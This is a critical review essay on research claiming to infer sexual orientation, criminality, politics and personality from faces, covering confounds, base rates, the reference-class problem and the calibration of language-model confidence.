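The most informative evidence comes from John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019). Leuner collected 20,910 new photographs from dating websites and built a classifier to predict sexual orientation, which reached 68% for men and 77% for women. He then blurred the pictures so heavily that little remained except brightness and colour. A classifier trained on the blurred pictures still reached 63% and 72%, so it is possible to achieve most of that accuracy without using the shape of features such as the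 nose or jaw.

The two studies also differed on which sex was easier to classify, with men easier in the original and women easier in Leuner's. We would expect the same result both times if the signal came from a fixed biological trace, whereas customs could easily differ between websites. But some of Leuner's results count against the critics. Head angle was unrelated to orientation in his photographs, and his models' predictions held up when people deliberately changed their make-up, glasses or facial hair. He left open how much of the signal came from the face itself.

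In their replies to critics, Kosinski and Wang list Leuner's paper as a successful replication, along with a 2022 paper by a different Wang. Both papers support the claim that dating photographs carry information about sexual orientation. But the 2022 paper is titled *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, which is close to what the critics had argued. The original paper also named grooming among the cues and warned that such classifiers threaten gay people's privacy. That warning holds wherever in the picture the signal lies, but the claim that sexual orientation shows in the face holds only if the signal is in the face itself.

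### How the source of the photographs can create the result

In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) explain how several teams came to report that they could recognise criminals. In their example, every criminal in a collection of photographs wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one, so a classifier could reach 100% accuracy by learning the colour of the hats.

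Wu and Zhang (2016) defended their own study, the first of these, in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They had collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men without beards or scars. The photographs of the 730 "criminals" came from police sources, and 330 of these men were wanted suspects. The photographs of the other 1,126 men came from the internet, and most were official portraits for the websites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. The best classifier was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 61% for labelling every man a non-criminal.

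To guard against false patterns, Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face, evened out the lighting and removed traces of file compression. They also retrained the classifiers with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random. Accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as proof that the classifiers hadn't just memorised the pictures. This test can't rule out the black-hat problem, though. Random labels mix police photographs with company portraits, so a classifier that had been telling the two sources apart would lose accuracy too.

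The facial features that Wu and Zhang found most telling also suggest a difference between the two sets of pictures. One was the angle between lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth, which was 19.6% smaller on average for the criminals. A slight smile widens that angle, and people tend to look pleasant in a portrait for their employer's website. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, which only looked "somewhat more relaxed". They conceded most of the point by saying this, since a relaxed expression, like a smile, is temporary.

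They also conceded that they had no data on the men's social class, and they expected the method's accuracy to drop if they could take it into account. They called it a "serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as the truth about criminality. They opposed any practical use of the method, and calculated that a man it flagged would have only about a 4% chance of being a criminal.

A later study by Hashemi and Hall reported 97% accuracy in telling "criminals" from "non-criminals". The "criminal" photos all came from one collection of printed police mugshots, scanned with one model of camera. The "non-criminal" photos came from five other collections and were taken directly of living people. The two groups also had different file formats. Mugshots show people who have been arrested, and some of them are innocent.

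Bowyer and colleagues showed how easy it is to get such a figure. They trained a simple classifier on 1,721 mugshots from the same source and 1,721 faces from a well-known collection of ordinary photographs. The classifier measured only the direction of edges in small patches of each image, yet it distinguished the two groups with 95.9% accuracy. When they tested it on 689 photographs from a third collection, whose subjects were very unlikely to be criminals, it labelled 63% of them criminal. One of the 97% study's authors told Bowyer and colleagues that the team had agreed to retract it.

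In 2020, Harrisburg University issued a press release about software that it said could predict "if someone is a criminal" from a picture of their face, with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. After an outcry, the university took the press release down and said the researchers were updating their paper. The publisher Springer Nature said it had rejected the paper. The method has not been published, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

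Bowyer and colleagues also argue that no such algorithm could work. They imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he thinks of committing a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. There is no sensible way to decide which of these show a "criminal" face. What counts as a crime also varies by place and time, as marijuana laws do.

This argument refutes the idea that a face can mark someone as a criminal, but it doesn't rule out a weak statistical link between looks and convictions. Courts might, for example, convict people with certain faces more readily. Bowyer and colleagues mention a Cornell study that took all its photographs from one source and found that people could pick out criminals slightly better than chance. They suggest fairer tests, such as comparing identical twins when only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people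 cropped from the same group photograph.

### Political orientation

Kosinski's later paper, *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), deals with some of these objections. He used photographs of more than a million Facebook and dating-site users in the United States, Britain and Canada. The classifier correctly told the liberal from the conservative in 72% of pairs, compared with 55% for human judges. Age, sex and ethnicity explain a little of this accuracy, since they are related to both looks and politics. Accuracy was still 69% when Kosinski compared only people who were alike in all three.

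People had chosen to post these pictures. Head position alone gave 58% accuracy and facial expression alone gave 57%, so the way people posed contributed somewhat to the accuracy. A profile photograph might also hint at where its owner lives or what kind of work they do.

Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang therefore photographed 591 people in a laboratory for a study published in 2024. The participants removed their jewellery and make-up, tied back their hair, covered their clothes and kept a neutral expression. After controlling for age, gender and ethnicity, the researchers found a correlation of 0.22 between the algorithm's predictions and participants' scores on a political questionnaire. By the conversion used earlier, this corresponds to correctly choosing the more conservative of two people about 57% of the time. Human raters did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.21.

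Andrews and colleagues think even this signal came from the way people held their heads. The algorithm relied most on the eyebrows, nostrils, outer lips and edge of the jaw, the areas whose proportions change most when the head tips forwards. The liberals' average face had a smaller chin and lower-set nose and lips, as if they had lowered their heads slightly. The researchers had told participants to keep the chin at a right angle to the body, but few people can do that precisely by feel. Andrews and colleagues recommend using a bite bar, which holds the jaw still.

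The tilt explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these participants. Kosinski and his co-authors also applied their laboratory model to everyday photographs of 3,401 politicians and found a correlation of about 0.13. The pattern therefore wasn't peculiar to one laboratory, though politicians on the left and right might also hold their heads differently. Either way, the signal was much weaker in carefully controlled photographs than in profile pictures.

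### How the "Photo Big 5" model learned personality

The most prominent current case is the "Photo Big 5", a set of scores for the Big Five personality traits. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) calculated these scores from photographs of about 96,000 people with MBA degrees and used them to predict the course of their careers. Their 2025 draft, which has the same title, contains the method and detailed figures.

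*Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that assesses personality from photographs of faces. The researchers recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through advertisements on social networks, offering them a free personality report. The volunteers answered a 75-item questionnaire and uploaded photographs of themselves, with instructions to face the camera with a neutral expression and no make-up. After screening out careless answers and unsuitable pictures, the researchers had 31,367 photographs of 12,447 people.

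The model consists of two networks. The first, trained on about two million faces from the internet, turns a photograph into 128 numbers that stay similar across different pictures of the same person. The second learned to predict questionnaire scores from those numbers. Kachur and colleagues trained separate versions for men and women on 90% of the volunteers and tested them on the remaining 1,245 people. The table gives the correlations between predicted and self-reported scores.

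| Trait | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The average correlation is 0.24. Kachur and colleagues say a model with that correlation can tell which of two people scores higher on a trait 58% of the time, and that this is better than the average stranger does after meeting someone in person. How well strangers do depends on the meeting, since the judges in the thin-slice study by Carney and colleagues reached 0.55 for extraversion after watching five minutes of conversation.

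The model predicts individual people's scores poorly. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.89 to 1.04 standard deviations, depending on the trait. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing the average score for everyone would produce an average error of only about 0.80. The model does worse because Kachur and colleagues scaled its predictions to vary as much as real scores do, and a correlation of 0.24 is too weak to justify so many extreme predictions.

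The model was tested on people it had never seen, so it did find a signal, but it is harder to say whether that signal is in the face. Kachur and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures could still contain traces of make-up, camera angle, slight expressions and other choices, and that they can't separate these from the shape of the face. Conscientious people may also follow the photo instructions more carefully. This would fit the finding that conscientiousness was the easiest trait to predict, although nobody has tested the idea.

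### What the Photo Big 5 predicts

Guenzel and colleagues applied an updated version of the model, trained on 128,453 people, to the LinkedIn photographs of 70,593 men and 26,316 women. All had graduated from one of the top 110 American MBA programmes between 2000 and 2023. The researchers did not know what these people earned, so they used estimates from Revelio Labs, a data company, based on each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority.

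The researchers worked out which combination of the five scores went with the highest pay and called it "desirable". They then compared the fifth of graduates who scored highest on this combination with the fifth who scored lowest. In their first job after the MBA, men in the top fifth earned an estimated 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and women 11.8% more than women in the bottom fifth. Adjusting for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph such as smiling or blur reduced the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. The scores also predicted the ranking of people's business schools and how long they stayed in their first job.

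Guenzel and colleagues point out that the 4.3% gap among men is larger than the 3.5% pay gap between Black and white men in the same data. This comparison makes the effect sound bigger than it is, because it compares the two extremes of one scale with the averages of two whole groups. The gap would also be above zero if the scores were random numbers, because the researchers chose the "desirable" combination to fit the same pay data. Chance alone would produce only a small gap in a sample this large, but it can produce a big one in smaller samples. Among 217 women from top-tier programmes, the gap was about 16%, though none of the five scores had a statistically significant relation to pay.

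The five scores alone explained 0.1% of the variation in business-school ranking among men and 1.2% among women, which is a more direct measure of their predictive power. Guenzel and colleagues answer that conventional predictors of career success, such as school rank, also explain little, and that employers use them anyway. This is a fair defence of adding the scores to a statistical model as one small factor, but it doesn't justify using them to judge what a particular graduate is like.

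### Why predicting pay does not show that personality was measured

No one compared the algorithm's scores with the graduates' actual personalities. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* and Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine, both note that the graduates took no personality test, though the magazine points to the model's validation on other datasets. Using the scores therefore requires assuming that a model built on photographs of Russian volunteers following instructions also works on the LinkedIn pictures American graduates chose.

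Pay can't replace that missing test, just as election results couldn't show which candidates were competent, because recruiters may simply prefer people who look dependable. The photographs may also reflect money, social class or industry customs. Bankers' portraits, for example, may share a style because their employers hired the photographers. Many of the photographs were probably taken after the men started the jobs whose pay they are supposed to predict. On average, the men finished their MBAs at about 30, but software judged them to look 34 in their photographs.

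Even if a score partly reflects personality, it could predict pay for another reason. The highest correlation in the table, 0.36, means that the predicted and self-reported scores share about 13% of their variation. The remaining 87% could include grooming, attractiveness or picture quality, any of which could explain the link with pay. Guenzel and colleagues adjust for several of these, but only as far as other software can measure them from the same photograph.

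The photo scores also correlate with one another differently from the questionnaire scores. In the questionnaires that Kachur and colleagues collected, men who described themselves as agreeable tended to describe themselves as conscientious too, with a correlation of 0.41. Among the male MBA graduates, the photo scores for these two traits had a correlation of −0.30. Among women, extraversion and neuroticism had a correlation of −0.40 in the questionnaires and 0.24 in the graduates' photo scores. When Kachur and colleagues tested the original model, both correlations had the same sign as in the questionnaires. Some difference is to be expected, because MBA graduates are a select group and the model has changed since, but two reversed correlations make it doubtful that the scores still measure the traits they are named after.

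Guenzel and colleagues offer several counterarguments. For example, the model gave 273 people similar scores from their LinkedIn photographs and from student directory photographs taken eight years earlier on average. This shows that the model detects something lasting, and that the scores don't come entirely from people's later jobs. But that lasting feature needn't be personality, since software that measured nose width would also give similar results for both photographs.

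They also compare their results with earlier research based on questionnaires. In both, conscientious people do better in education and extraverts do worse, while both tend to succeed at work. This is the best evidence that the scores contain some information about personality, but it is fairly weak because the comparison covers only five traits and some don't match. For example, men who scored as more agreeable tended to go to better business schools, while women who did tended to go to worse ones. The 2026 version adds that people tend to work in occupations that value the traits inferred from their photos, and earn more when those traits suit the job. Real personality differences would produce this pattern, but so would employers hiring people who look suited to the job.

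Guenzel and colleagues suggest that faces and personality might be linked through shared genes, hormones, and the way other people react to someone's looks, but they leave it to other researchers to find out which of these, if any, is at work. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a favourable response to the paper on Marginal Revolution, an economics blogger admits to being unable to explain in simple terms what the five traits are, because the method is machine learning. This is a problem for a measure whose five parts already have familiar names.

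The researchers don't recommend using the scores to choose employees. They call reading personality from faces "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form", because it judges people by features they can hardly change. Someone who worked hard to become more conscientious might get no credit, since their face would look the same. In the summary of their 2025 draft, however, they described the method as suitable for wide adoption in hiring. They left that out of the 2026 summary and warned about the growing use of such scores to screen applicants.

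### Which claims survive

The claims made for these algorithms have fared very differently.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms can recognise criminals by their faces with about 90% accuracy or more | Refuted | The criminals' photographs came from different sources from everyone else's |
| The accuracy of the sexual-orientation classifier is strong support for the prenatal hormone theory | Refuted | Grooming and other choices could produce the same accuracy |
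| Dating photographs predict sexual orientation better than chance | Survives | Independent researchers found the same with new photographs |
| Photographs that people choose themselves predict politics and self-reported personality better than chance | Survives | The models worked on people they had not been trained on, with about 72% of pairs right for politics and 58% for personality |
| Photo Big 5 scores are related to business-school rank and estimated pay | Survives as a small statistical link | The samples are large, but the scores explain very little of the variation |
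| The fixed shape of the face reveals sexual orientation or politics | Disputed | Grooming, pose and head tilt remain possible explanations |
| The Photo Big 5 measures the personality of MBA graduates | Disputed | Nobody has compared the scores with personality tests taken by the same people |

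## From a group pattern to a claim about one person

Suppose the patterns that survive are as strong as the researchers reported, and hold for the man in the dark jumper as well as for the people in the studies. A user who asks whether he is honest or gay wants to know about him, but the studies only report how looks and traits go together across hundreds or thousands of people. Applying a group pattern to one man takes some arithmetic, and the evidence it provides about him is usually much weaker than the published figure suggests.

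### What a correlation of 0.14 says about one face

The meta-analysis by Foo and colleagues put the correlation between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy at 0.14. Assume that both qualities follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations from the average. A person's trustworthiness is then a small part that goes with their looks and a large part that doesn't:

trustworthiness = 0.14 × looks + 0.99 × everything else

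The 0.99 is √(1 − 0.14²), which keeps the overall spread at 1.

We can plot each person as a point, with looks on the horizontal axis and "everything else" on the vertical axis. The two are independent, so the cloud of points is round, and the share of people in any wedge from the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. People with above-median looks fill the right half of the plot, a wedge of 180 degrees. A straight line through the centre separates people with above-median trustworthiness, who are above the line, from those below the median. If looks were unrelated to trustworthiness, this line would be horizontal and would cut the right half into two wedges of 90 degrees. A correlation of 0.14 tilts the line by 8 degrees, the angle whose sine is 0.14, so the upper wedge grows to 98 degrees. Since 98/180 is 0.54, a person with above-median looks has above-median trustworthiness about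 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To reach 75%, the correlation would have to be 0.71.

A more extreme face doesn't make the judgment much more reliable. Only about one face in 44 looks at least two standard deviations more trustworthy than average. People whose faces are exactly two standard deviations above average are, on average, 0.14 × 2 = 0.28 standard deviations more trustworthy than the population. Their trustworthiness still has a standard deviation of 0.99, almost as large as the population's. The population median is therefore 0.28/0.99 = 0.283 of the group's standard deviations below the group's average. About 61% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the other 39% of these people are less trustworthy than the median person.

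Some psychologists convert correlations into accuracy with a method that gives higher figures. The textbook chapter from W. W. Norton describes undergraduates who sat together in small groups for 15 minutes without talking and then rated one another. For three traits, the correlations were above 0.30. The chapter adds half the correlation to 50%, which gives 65 correct ratings in 100, and concludes that such ratings are about twice as likely to be right as wrong. This method suits judgments and traits that each come in two equally common kinds. For traits that vary by degree along a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 gives about 60 correct ratings in 100.

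The choice of photograph matters too. *Social Attributions from Faces* (Todorov, Olivola and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which ratings of seven qualities varied about as much between pictures of one person as between different people, or more. A man whose face is two standard deviations above average in one photograph may therefore look ordinary in another.

### From ranking pairs to judging one man

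Kosinski and Wang's classifier had a pairwise accuracy of 81% for men when it was given one photograph of each. A user with a photograph of only one man has no pair to compare. To get a yes or no answer, someone has to choose a threshold score and flag every man above it.

As a simple model, suppose that gay and straight men's scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the gay men's curve centred d standard deviations higher. If we draw one man from each group, the difference between their scores averages d and has a standard deviation of √2. The gay man scores higher whenever that difference is above zero. For this to happen 81% of the time, d/√2 must be 0.878, so d is about 1.24.

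The symmetric threshold lies halfway between the two centres, 0.62 standard deviations from each. About 73% of each group's bell curve lies on the same side of the threshold as its centre. The classifier therefore flags 73% of gay men (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 73% of straight men unflagged (its specificity). Both figures are lower than the 81%, even before accounting for the base rate.

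Take 1,000 men of whom 5%, or 50, are gay. The classifier flags about 37 of the 50, but it also flags 27% of the 950 straight men, which is about 254. Of the 291 flagged men, 37 are gay, or about one in eight. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

chance that a flagged person has the trait = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

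Here Bayes' rule gives (0.05 × 0.73) ÷ (0.05 × 0.73 + 0.95 × 0.27), or about 0.125. The flag more than doubles the chance that a man is gay, but he is still most probably straight.

The chance that a flagged person has the trait depends heavily on the threshold and the base rate. The table gives this chance for the same model, with a pairwise accuracy of 81% throughout.

| Base rate | Symmetric threshold: catches 73% of true cases, wrongly flags 27% of the rest | Stricter: catches 34%, wrongly flags 5% | Very strict: catches 14%, wrongly flags 1% |
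|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 5% | 13% | 27% | 42% |
| 20% | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| 50% | 73% | 87% | 93% |

Studies often use samples in which about half the people have the trait, so their results come from the bottom row. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study in which 24 students looked at 400 faces and judged whether each person was gay. Half were, and the students were right 60% of the time. If they were right about 60% of each group, then in a population where 4% of people are gay, someone they called gay would have about a 6% chance of being gay.

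Gelman and colleagues also work out when a flag is more likely to be right than wrong. True flags must outnumber false ones, so the base rate times the sensitivity must exceed the share of people without the trait times the false-alarm rate. At a base rate of 4%, a classifier that identified every gay person would still have to classify about 96% of straight people correctly. One that classified about 90% of each group correctly would be wrong about nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged.

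A very strict threshold can meet this condition. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics, gives the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with the 91% pairwise accuracy that theirs reached with five photographs of each man. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, as are 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. Gelman and colleagues wrote that neither study they examined suggested that most people flagged in the general population would be gay, but this is too pessimistic for a classifier that uses five photographs of each person and a strict enough threshold.

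With a single photograph per man, the bell-curve model gives about 30 gay men in the top 100 and six in the top ten. These figures are uncertain because they depend on the far ends of the curves, where there are very few people to check the model against. A man a user asks about is also unlikely to be among the ten highest scorers in a thousand.

### Doing worse than the base rate

*Fooled by First Impressions?* (Olivola and Todorov, 2010) analyzed more than a million judgments from a popular website where people guessed others' characteristics from photographs. In this first study, the guesses were generally less accurate than those of people who saw no photograph and relied on their own knowledge of how common each characteristic was. The gap was widest for characteristics with very uneven base rates, such as sexual orientation and drug use. People who know the base rate should do at least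 as well with a photograph as without one, since they can always ignore it.

In the second study, over a thousand participants looked at photographs of American politicians and guessed whether each was a Republican or a Democrat. The share of Republicans ranged from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, and the researchers told half the participants what it was. Someone who knew that 90% were Republicans could have been right 90% of the time by always answering "Republican", but participants fell far short of that. According to Todorov and colleagues, participants beat the base rate only when the two parties were equally common, which is rare outside a laboratory.

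By Bayes' rule, the participants should have ignored the faces. If 90% of the politicians are Republicans, the odds that any one of them is a Republican are nine to one, so a face would have to be nine times as common among Democrats as among Republicans to make the odds even. In a separate study of rival candidates, people picked out the Republican from a pair 56% of the time. Under the bell-curve model, with a signal that weak, no face a participant is likely to see would be close to nine times as common among Democrats.

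Even the 56% accuracy came largely from obvious differences between the candidates. Republicans were more often male, white and older than their rivals. When Olivola and other colleagues looked only at pairs of the same gender and ethnicity who were less than 25 years apart in age, accuracy fell to 50.7%. On the full set of pairs, simple rules that used only gender, ethnicity and age, and guessed at random when these didn't differ, did much better than the human judges. The judges had relied on subtle impressions and made too little use of the obvious cues.

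Overall accuracy suits some tasks better than others. Kosinski and Wang accept that calling every man straight would be right about 93% of the time, but object that this rule would never find a gay man. (They compare the 93% with 91% for their own model, but the 91% is pairwise accuracy. At the symmetric threshold, the model would classify roughly 83% of men correctly.) Their objection is a good one for somebody searching a large population. It is weaker for Olivola and Todorov's participants, whose task was to judge each person correctly, and a user who asks about one man is in much the same position.

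### One person, many groups

In the first column of the table, the same score means a 3%, 13% or 41% chance, depending on the base rate. To choose a row for the man in the jumper, we have to decide which group to place him in. He is a man, a young man, perhaps a Londoner, a member of a choir and a user of some dating app. The share of gay men may differ between these groups, and the rates themselves don't determine which one applies to him. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces this reference-class problem back to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach.

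Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give a real example of a mistaken appearance judgment of this kind. The historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, was walking through the club when a white woman gave him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so someone who looked only at his race might have thought he probably worked there. But every attendant wore a uniform, so the share of attendants among people without uniforms was zero.

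The woman could have avoided the mistake by using a more informative group. More generally, we could describe a person as fully as possible and use the rate among people who fit the description, but the group shrinks as we add details. Roth and Tolbert consider an insurer who wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. Nobody else is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to ignore some of the differences between her and other people, and the death rate depends on which differences it ignores.

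More sophisticated models don't remove the choice. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviewed methods that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk and found that equally valid ones can give very different figures for the same patient. Hu makes a related point about scores that are calibrated within groups. If a score is calibrated for both men and women, 30% of the men and 30% of the women who score 0.3 have the trait. But each of those people also belongs to groups defined by age, town or occupation, where the figure may not be 30%. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every group, because the people any other predictor gets wrong can be grouped together.

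*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem" because one can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets one cares about. This works well for an insurer, who knows which customers the prices are for. But a model given an uncaptioned photograph isn't told what set the man comes from, and the user may not know either. The main point also still holds under this proposal, since a different choice of set would give the same man a different probability.

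Roth and Tolbert think the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. If two models disagree about a large number of patients, researchers can look at what happened to those patients and find out which model was further off. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that this is possible because researchers can use data to measure the average probability for a large group, even though they can't measure any one individual's. A model whose predictions don't match that average must be wrong, so two equally well-supported models can't go on disagreeing about a large part of the population.

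As Roth and Tolbert acknowledge, this doesn't settle the probability for any single person. It also requires a record of what turned out to be true. Hospitals know which patients came back, but no one has a record of which strangers in photographs were honest.

### When a weak signal is better than none

A weak signal can still be useful. A lender making 1,000 loans might know nothing about the applicants except their faces. If the correlation between looks and trustworthiness were 0.14, lending only to people with above-median looks would yield about 545 borrowers of above-median trustworthiness, compared with 500 from lending at random. Those 45 extra borrowers could be worth a significant amount of money, although the lender would know hardly more about any one borrower.

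Kosinski and Wang give a better example from medicine, a disease that affects one person in 100. If half the people a test picks out have the disease, the test does fifty times better than picking at random, even though the other half are healthy. The test is useful because doctors can examine everyone it picks out and send the healthy ones home. Without that examination, they would have to treat all of them or none.

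A weak signal is better than none when the person using it combines it with the base rate, when the small shift in probability could change what they do, and when the signal adds something to what they already know. The signal from the candidates' faces mostly failed the last condition, because it nearly vanished when comparing candidates of the same gender, ethnicity and age.

A user who wants a yes or a no about one man gets much less from it. At a base rate of 5%, the best guess before seeing the photograph is that he isn't gay. After a flag at the symmetric threshold the chance is 13%, so the best guess is the same. A model that reported "13%" would have used the signal correctly, assuming 5% was the right base rate. A model that turned the flag into "yes" would be wrong about seven flagged men in eight, and would have done better without the photograph. (Whether even a high probability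 would entitle it to say "yes" is a further question.)

Weak signals can also distract people from strong ones. Todorov and colleagues describe an investment game in which computer-generated faces represented the other players, so the faces gave no information about how the players would behave. Participants favoured trustworthy-looking partners even when the researchers showed them each partner's past behaviour, although the preference was weaker in that case.

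## Calibration when there is no answer to check against

A model's estimate that a man has a 13% chance of being gay can be wrong, but his case alone can't show that. Even if he is gay, 13% may be the right figure for men with his score. To test such estimates, researchers have to collect many of them and find out which people have the trait. The model is calibrated if about 13% of the men given a 13% estimate are gay, and if its other estimates match the actual rates equally well.

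### Scoring a stated probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A claim stated with 80% confidence scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if true and 0.64 if false. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. A speaker who thinks a claim is 70% likely can expect the best score by saying 70%, and a worse one by overstating or understating their confidence.

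Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Calculating reliability, resolution and uncertainty starts with grouping the claims by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the share of its claims that are true. Despite the name, lower reliability is better, and a perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share true in each group and the share true overall, so it is large when true and false claims end up in different groups. Uncertainty is the share true overall times the share false overall, and no model can change it.

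Suppose 110 of 200 people are extraverted, meaning that they score above an agreed cutoff on a questionnaire. One model gives everybody a 55% probability of being extraverted. A second gives half of the people 65% and the other half 45%, which are the true shares of extraverts in those halves. A third divides people into the same halves but gives them 90% and 20%.

| What the model says | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
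|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| 65% or 45% | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.2475 | 0.2375 |
| 90% or 20% | 0.0625 | 0.0100 | 0.2475 | 0.3000 |

The model that always outputs 55% is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, since anyone who knew the base rate could give the same answer without a photograph. The model that outputs 90% or 20% separates people exactly as well as the one that outputs 65% or 45%, but its probabilities are so exaggerated that it scores worse than the model that always outputs 55%.

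With real evidence from faces, a calibrated model would be close to the first row. If the correlation between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy is 0.14, a model could give people who look more trustworthy than the median a 54% chance of above-median trustworthiness, and everyone else a 46% chance. Its resolution would be 0.04², or 0.0016, so its Brier score would be 0.2484 instead of 0.25. Using the full range of how trustworthy people look, instead of splitting them at the median, would raise the resolution only to about 0.003. A calibrated model would therefore give nearly the same probability for every stranger, and a model that gives very different probabilities for different faces is probably overconfident.

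Papers on language models often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bands of similar confidence and average the gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers in each band. Like reliability, ECE ignores resolution. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) also reports pairwise accuracy, here meaning how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one.

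### Getting a confidence figure out of a model

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. If the model has to answer yes or no and gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, researchers can treat 80% as its confidence. Companies don't always give access to these probabilities, and the probabilities are less informative when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has written in its reasoning that the answer is C, that text raises the probability of "C" in the final answer.

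Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage is itself generated text and may not match the probabilities the model used to generate its answer.

Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The chatbot that calls a man honest in 55 out of 100 conversations would have a confidence of 55%. With longer answers, researchers first have to group the ones that mean the same thing. Like consensus among human judges, this agreement shows that an answer is stable but not that it is right. A model that has picked up the stereotype about round faces might call the same man naive in all 100 conversations.

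### How well calibrated the models are

Some early research favoured asking models how confident they are. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that, for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence could be better calibrated than estimates of the underlying probabilities. But other studies found that most stated figures fell between 80 and 100, and that vision-language models were severely overconfident. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), which recounts this history, adds that larger models are usually better calibrated mainly because they get more answers right, and that models of every size are still overconfident.

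Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released by 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. This suggests they will often be overconfident when judging people from their appearance, because many of these judgments are so hard that even the best-informed answer is barely better than a guess.

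One of their tests, LifeEval, resembles an appearance judgment in that the model knows very little about the person, only their sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The people are imaginary, so the researchers compared the stated confidence with real frequencies from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The table gives averages over all four margins for five of the models.

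| Model | Stated confidence | True probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% |

The models all guessed about equally well and differed almost entirely in how sure they said they were. Among models that reason before answering, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. A model can therefore state sensible odds about a person it knows almost nothing about. This may be partly because the life tables are public and could have been in its training data, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, but no such table exists for honesty by face shape.

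They also left out 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. Hedges are generally hard to score because a "maybe" commits the speaker to so little that no outcome clearly counts against it.

More recent models have the same weakness. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, July 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser, who picks answers blindly but states the true odds of being right. With four options, for example, the guesser would always state 25% and score about 0.19. Some of the questions were categorised as "unknowable", which presumably meant unknowable to the model and not to everyone, since a Brier score requires an answer key.

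Small models can be far worse calibrated. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 14% of mathematics questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.77, so its average stated confidence must have been about 90%.

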